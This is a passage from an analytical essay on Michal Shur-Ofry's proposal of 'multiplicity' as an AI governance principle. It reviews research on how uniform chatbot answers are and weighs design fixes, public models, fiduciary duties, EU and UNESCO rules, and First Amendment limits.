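Their more serious criticism concerns how Jiang's team measured similarity. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings should get similar lists. Jiang's team treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that two answers to one request will look alike anyway, because they share a subject and a format. When they took pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8.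 Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. But her team collected no human answers, and without them nobody can tell how unusual that similarity is.

For Shur-Ofry's argument, how often the river metaphor appears matters more than the details of the dispute. Much of the variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river, so a person who gets a single metaphor will usually get that one. The answers that listed several are close to what she wants from chatbots, and some models already give them without being asked.

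### Facts and claims in longer answers

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied longer answers from 27 models on 155 topics, including important people and events from 12 countries. They split 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated how many equally common claims would give the same entropy.

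Every model produced a narrower range of claims than a Google search on the same topic. This fits Shur-Ofry's contrast between chatbots and search engines, although the researchers counted claims from the top 40 pages, and few people read that many. On topics about particular countries, what the models learned in training matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. This supports her concern about Israel and other small cultures more directly than any count of television series does.

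Answers became substantially more diverse between the models of late 2022 and those of 2025 in every family except Qwen. Giving a model search results to draw on also made its answers more diverse, especially for countries such as the United States, whose search results were more varied. But larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones.

The rise may not conflict with Parikh's results, because the two studies measured different things. A newer model may make a wider range of claims in an essay about a country and still give the same first answer when it has to choose one. Shur-Ofry's examples include both kinds of question, and improvement on one doesn't show improvement on the other.

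### Other ways to get more variety

Temperature is a less useful control than it was in 2023. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make a model's answers almost identical, 47 of the 105 services showed no change. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. A user or outside developer may therefore be unable to raise the temperature either. Many models now reason step by step by default. With this reasoning switched off, 22 of 25 models gave less conventional answers.

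Asking for variety still works to some extent. Jiang's team had concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, partly because another method of picking words had helped little. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity. However, the new answers can also cluster. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, he got 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

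Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made models reason in one of 15 languages and then answer in English. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, 29% of answers were distinct when it reasoned in English, 41% when it reasoned in Hebrew, and 44% when it used a different language each time. Across the four models tested, reasoning in other languages lowered an AI judge's quality scores by only one to two points out of 100 on average. The drop was sometimes larger, and one model lost almost seven points when it reasoned in Hebrew.

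This method also did more for cultural variety, where *Growing a Tail* had found little improvement. Xu and Zhang gave the models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and scored the spread of their answers from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B scored 40 when it reasoned in English. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 lowered the score to 39, asking for novel answers raised it to 53, and mixing languages raised it to 59. But a larger Qwen model scored slightly higher when asked for novelty than when it mixed languages. The score measures only how widely the answers are spread, so a model that picked options at random would score very high.

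## How would multiplicity work in design and in law?

To justify a new principle, Shur-Ofry has to show that existing AI principles don't already deal with the problem. In the 2023 draft of *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, she examines explainability, bias prevention, and data security.

Explainability rules require developers to explain how a system reaches its results. They matter most for decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan. Shur-Ofry thinks they would do a little for multiplicity, since a description of the training data could show users that a chatbot draws on a limited range of texts. But someone who has received a sensible recipe is unlikely to look for that description, and developers can't fully explain a particular answer. Even a perfect explanation of why a model suggested *The Sopranos* wouldn't tell users about alternatives such as *The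 Bridge*.

Rules on bias and security address faults in particular systems or decisions, while the harm Shur-Ofry describes comes from the combined effect of millions of answers that are each faultless. Bias rules mostly concern discrimination. A Canadian bill, which never became law, defined biased output as output that puts an individual at an unjustified disadvantage on a prohibited ground of discrimination. Recommending *The Sopranos* doesn't meet that definition, and Shur-Ofry says that treating every mainstream answer as biased would be "impractical and unjustified". Security rules protect a system from tampering, which makes its answers more reliable but not necessarily less narrow.

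### What the law already includes

In 2023 Shur-Ofry wrote that none of the American, British, European and Canadian schemes she had reviewed explicitly included multiplicity or diversity among its principles. She acknowledges in the Hebrew article that this is no longer quite true. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Recital 27, in the Act's non-binding introduction, refers to seven ethical principles that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. One is to develop and use AI in a way that promotes "cultural diversity". Article 95 encourages companies to put such principles into voluntary codes of conduct. She calls this a partial first step.

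It is a small step, since a company could claim to follow the recital by hiring a varied team and serving all its customers equally while its chatbot recommended the same five series to everyone. The Act's binding duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, mainly concern technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to society as a whole. Shur-Ofry also calls the harm she describes systemic, but it would be hard to fit under the Act's definition, which covers only risks that come specifically from advanced capabilities. Less capable models can give repetitive answers too.

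UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI comes closer to what she wants. In its chapter on culture, UNESCO asks governments to work with technology companies to promote a diverse supply of cultural works and to make sure recommendation algorithms help people find local ones. UNESCO's members adopted it a year before ChatGPT appeared, but a chatbot that suggests television series does much the same job as a recommendation algorithm. The recommendation isn't binding either. So diversity appears in existing AI principles, but neither these texts nor the Act's binding duties require developers to offer varied answers.

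The Israeli government's policy of December 2023 fits her original claim best. It proposes six ethical principles, based on those of the OECD, and none of them covers multiplicity or cultural diversity. It discusses varied training data only as a way to reduce discrimination. The principles have no legal force, and the policy leaves binding rules to sector regulators, such as those for medicine and finance, so general-purpose chatbots would probably escape them. The policy also distinguishes the level of risk in using AI to recommend a film or a song from that in using it to diagnose an illness or decide on a loan. This is right for a single recommendation, but the harm that worries Shur-Ofry appears only across many recommendations, so a regulator who judges them one at a time will miss it.

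### The kosher cheeseburger

Shur-Ofry's cooking example is a good test of her remedies because the missing alternative is easy to name. It began with an Israeli television item in which the chef Ruthie Rousso and a journalist asked ChatGPT to make its recipe for spaghetti and meatballs kosher. The chatbot removed the parmesan. Rousso was surprised that it hadn't suggested replacing the meat, and said "there is a moral issue here". Shur-Ofry got the same result with a cheeseburger, and the chatbot suggested a veggie burger only after a follow-up question.

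Shur-Ofry points to ChatGPT's "regenerate" button as an existing example of multiplicity by design. The button signals that the first answer isn't the only possible one, but pressing it draws another answer from the same model, with the same tendencies. If the model replaced the meat in one answer out of ten, a user would need seven answers for a better than even chance of seeing a veggie burger. Few people with a usable recipe will ask for six more. A higher temperature might improve the odds, but each user would still see one recipe at a time.

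She also recommends tentative wording. One of ChatGPT's replies named the three most important people of the nineteenth century without qualification. Another began by saying that the choice was difficult and depended on one's perspective. Shur-Ofry prefers the tentative reply because it leaves room for disagreement, but both replies named Napoleon, Queen Victoria and Abraham Lincoln, so the tentative wording added no variety. Similarly, a chatbot could write "there are many ways to make this kosher" and still leave out the veggie burger. It would help more to write "you can replace either the cheese or the meat", because the user then knows the options.

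A sentence naming one real alternative also deals with much of the worry that multiplicity would make answers longer and less useful, because it adds only a few words. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't want an essay on kosher cooking, and people would soon ignore a standard warning under every answer, as they ignore cookie notices. Keeping the addition short is harder when a question has many reasonable answers, such as who the important people of the nineteenth century were, because no single sentence could cover them.

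Broader training data would do little to fix the cheeseburger example. ChatGPT could already produce a veggie burger on request, so the problem was which answer it gave first, though more vegetarian cookbooks might change the odds. Broader data matters much more for small cultures, whose works may be scarce in a model's training data. In her essay on collective memory, Shur-Ofry explains that copyright is one reason for this scarcity. It lasts so long that it can stop museums and archives from digitising material that is several generations old, and developers can't train a model on material that hasn't been digitised. She suggests legal exceptions that would let these institutions digitise entire collections, as some countries already allow.

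In the Hebrew article, she adds that companies could teach developers about the models' tendency toward the mainstream and hire more varied teams. She admits that the most ambitious measure she mentions, replacing next-word prediction, sounds revolutionary.

The measure that worked in her test was a follow-up question. This supports her call for AI literacy, meaning a basic understanding of how LLMs work and why their answers lean towards what is popular. In Hebrew University's press release, she says it would encourage people to ask follow-up questions and compare answers. A user with this habit could get the veggie burger without any new feature or law. But people have to suspect that something is missing before they will ask. Rousso noticed the gap because she is a chef, and someone who can't cook has less reason to ask.

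### Who picks the alternatives?

Offering alternatives still requires choosing which ones to list. Rousso thought of animals, but another cook might care more about cost, health or a stricter reading of the kosher rules, and want a different list. Shur-Ofry holds that no arrangement of information is neutral, so a chatbot that offered three options would still reflect its developer's view of which three matter.

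In the Hebrew article, Shur-Ofry describes the principle as neutral about content because it doesn't prohibit any answer and presents more of them. The principle is neutral, but a developer who applies it still has to choose which answers to include. That is a reason for regulators not to write the lists of answers themselves. Keeping things as they are wouldn't avoid the problem, since a developer whose chatbot gives one answer has also made a choice that is harder to see.

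Applying multiplicity would require some way to recognise shallow variety. Three brands of vegan cheese would count as three answers, even though they are all the same idea. The experiments in *Growing a Tail* had a similar weakness, since nearly all the extra television series were in English. A useful alternative has to differ in a way the user might care about, which is much harder to check than the number of answers.

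Another risk is false balance, where a chatbot presents a factual matter as open to debate. Shur-Ofry limits multiplicity to questions with several acceptable answers. Real cheese on beef, for example, isn't an acceptable answer to a request for a kosher cheeseburger, because it breaks the rule the user asked the chatbot to follow. In her essay on collective memory, she also supports a duty of "integrity" for those who use AI to present the past, which would require them to aim for accuracy. Under both principles, a chatbot could describe what Hiroshima means to different communities, but it couldn't offer Holocaust denial as one more narrative.

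This works for clear cases, but less well where people disagree about whether a question is settled, as they often do in nutrition or economics. If a law punished narrow answers and said nothing about accuracy, developers would have a reason to treat doubtful cases as open. Any rule would therefore need to include the limit on multiplicity as well as the principle.

For some questions, the typical answer is the right one. *Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) proposes that judges use generative AI as evidence of common usage and expectations when they interpret vague legal standards. A judge who needs to know what most people understand by a phrase has little use for unusual readings. But Shur-Ofry's worry about training data applies too, because the majority view in a model's training text may not be the majority view in the court's country.

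Computer scientists who work on "pluralistic alignment" distinguish several goals that Shur-Ofry tends to combine. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways for a model to be pluralistic. It could present the range of reasonable answers in one reply, which for the cheeseburger would mean naming both substitutions. It could adopt whichever viewpoint a user asks for, and so give a vegetarian the veggie burger. Or it could give different answers in the same proportions as a particular population would, replacing the meat as often as kosher cooks do.

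The stronger version of multiplicity, in which users see the alternatives themselves, corresponds to presenting the range of answers. A higher temperature can at best bring a model closer to a population's proportions, and Shur-Ofry doubts that adapting to each user solves the problem. A model can succeed at one of these goals and fail at another. If a third of kosher cooks replaced the meat, a model that did so in a third of its replies would match that proportion, but each user would still see only one option.

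### Second opinions and public models

In the cheeseburger example, a second AI opinion would help if the other model happened to replace the meat first. Shur-Ofry expects models to differ because their developers use different data, training methods and ways of presenting answers. In her view, simply having several models available would make each seem less like an oracle, and comparing them could also expose mistakes. She doesn't want one model to supervise another, which some proposals for AI oversight recommend.

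But the default answers of different models overlap heavily. Suppose two models each suggest a veggie burger in one answer out of ten. Asking both raises the chance of seeing one from 10% to 19%, the same as pressing "regenerate" once on a single model. Asking a second model is more useful than regenerating only if its usual answers differ from the first model's.

Shur-Ofry worries that there will be too few models to choose from, because the cost of data and computing power favours a handful of large companies. She discusses competition law as a remedy, along with proposals to make the largest companies share data with others. Given Parikh's census of 105 models, similarity between models seems a bigger problem than their number. Data sharing would help new companies enter the market, but it could also make models more similar. If the companies all trained on the same data, their models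 would lose one of the differences that are supposed to make second opinions useful.

Publicly funded models suit Shur-Ofry's argument better, because a government can pay for one that is deliberately different. She compares them to public broadcasters, which many democracies run alongside private channels, and cites research that links strong public broadcasting to cultural diversity. According to reports she cites, Japan, Germany, France and South Korea have built or supported such models. A model trained on local material might include figures like Theodor Herzl in a list of important people.

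In her essay on collective memory, Shur-Ofry also argues on economic grounds that a shared past is a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Markets tend to provide too little of such goods, so private companies have little reason to collect a small community's records. The analogy between a public model and public broadcasting is limited, because a broadcaster pays for new programmes while a public model mostly reuses existing material. A public model will also make little difference if people go on using ChatGPT.

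Shur-Ofry recognises that a state could shape how people remember the past by choosing the training data for its own model. In the Hebrew article she notes that this is a particular concern in non-democratic countries. She therefore wants public models to exist alongside varied private ones. This reduces the danger only where the government lets people choose freely between them.

### Two legal routes

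The 2023 draft describes two ways to give multiplicity legal force. The first is based on the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of the information fiduciary. Balkin argued that companies that collect large amounts of personal data should owe their users duties similar to those a lawyer owes a client, since users trust these companies and can't see what they do. Shur-Ofry argues that LLM providers have the same kind of power, and that their duties should include reasonable steps towards multiplicity. Courts could adapt these duties to different situations, which is useful because multiplicity means different things for different subjects, such as recipes and history.

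She also identifies the main weakness, which is that a user who receives a valuable and reliable answer "will face difficulties in establishing a breach of fiduciary duties". For example, someone who asked for a kosher cheeseburger and got one would struggle to show a loss in court. Fiduciaries also owe their duties to particular people, while some of the harm falls on people who may never use the chatbot, such as a Danish director whose series it doesn't mention. A public authority could enforce the duty for everyone, but that would amount to regulation.

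Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the information fiduciary proposal influenced academic debate but "never took hold in law". He doesn't think fiduciary thinking itself was the mistake, and he describes more recent work by Balkin and Ian Ayres, who would apply fiduciary standards to AI systems that perform fiduciary functions. An AI that manages someone's savings might qualify, but one that recommends a television series almost certainly wouldn't.

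Shur-Ofry seems to rely on fiduciary duties less than she did. The abstract of the 2025 version of *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* mentions ethical and regulatory schemes but not fiduciary duties. Her proposals in the Hebrew article also depend on regulation and industry codes. But in her 2025 essay on collective memory, she still supports "memory fiduciaries", where the provider has a narrower job and users have a clearer reason to expect care.

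The second route is to add multiplicity to AI regulation and to companies' own codes. In the Hebrew article she leaves open whether the principle should be binding, but argues that a declaration alone wouldn't be enough. Governments could, for example, give legal or commercial advantages to companies that meet a voluntary standard. She also hopes that if a few leading companies adopted the principle, others would follow. Google's AI principles, she notes, already treat diversity as a consideration when the company builds, labels and checks datasets, but that falls some way short of a commitment to varied answers.

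Her model for turning a design idea into law is privacy by design, usually credited to Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario. Under this principle, engineers protect privacy in a product's default settings, and the European Union made a version of it binding in its data protection law. The precedent shows that lawmakers are willing to regulate defaults. But a privacy regulator can ask whether an app collects data it doesn't need, and no question about multiplicity is as simple. A regulator could easily check that a chatbot displays a notice, but the notice might achieve very little. A test of how much a model's answers vary would be more demanding, but developers could pass it by adding trivial variety.

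### Could a government require it?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits laws that force people or companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. Shur-Ofry answers this concern in the Hebrew article by arguing that multiplicity serves free expression, because it bans nothing and gives people access to more ideas. She also draws on Balkin's view that free speech includes the right to help make culture, a view that can justify some duties on companies that control the flow of information.

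This is a reasonable account of what free speech is for, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1974, when it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had attacked them. That law, too, banned nothing and gave readers more views. The Court had allowed comparable rules for broadcasters in 1969, partly because frequencies were scarce, a limit that doesn't apply to chatbots. It is also uncertain how far a chatbot's answer counts as its developer's speech.

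A requirement to show particular alternatives would probably be the hardest to defend. Courts have been more tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts in their advertising, so a short notice that other answers exist might have a better chance. A chatbot's answer isn't an advertisement, though. A government that funded its own model or paid for AI literacy lessons wouldn't force any company to say anything.
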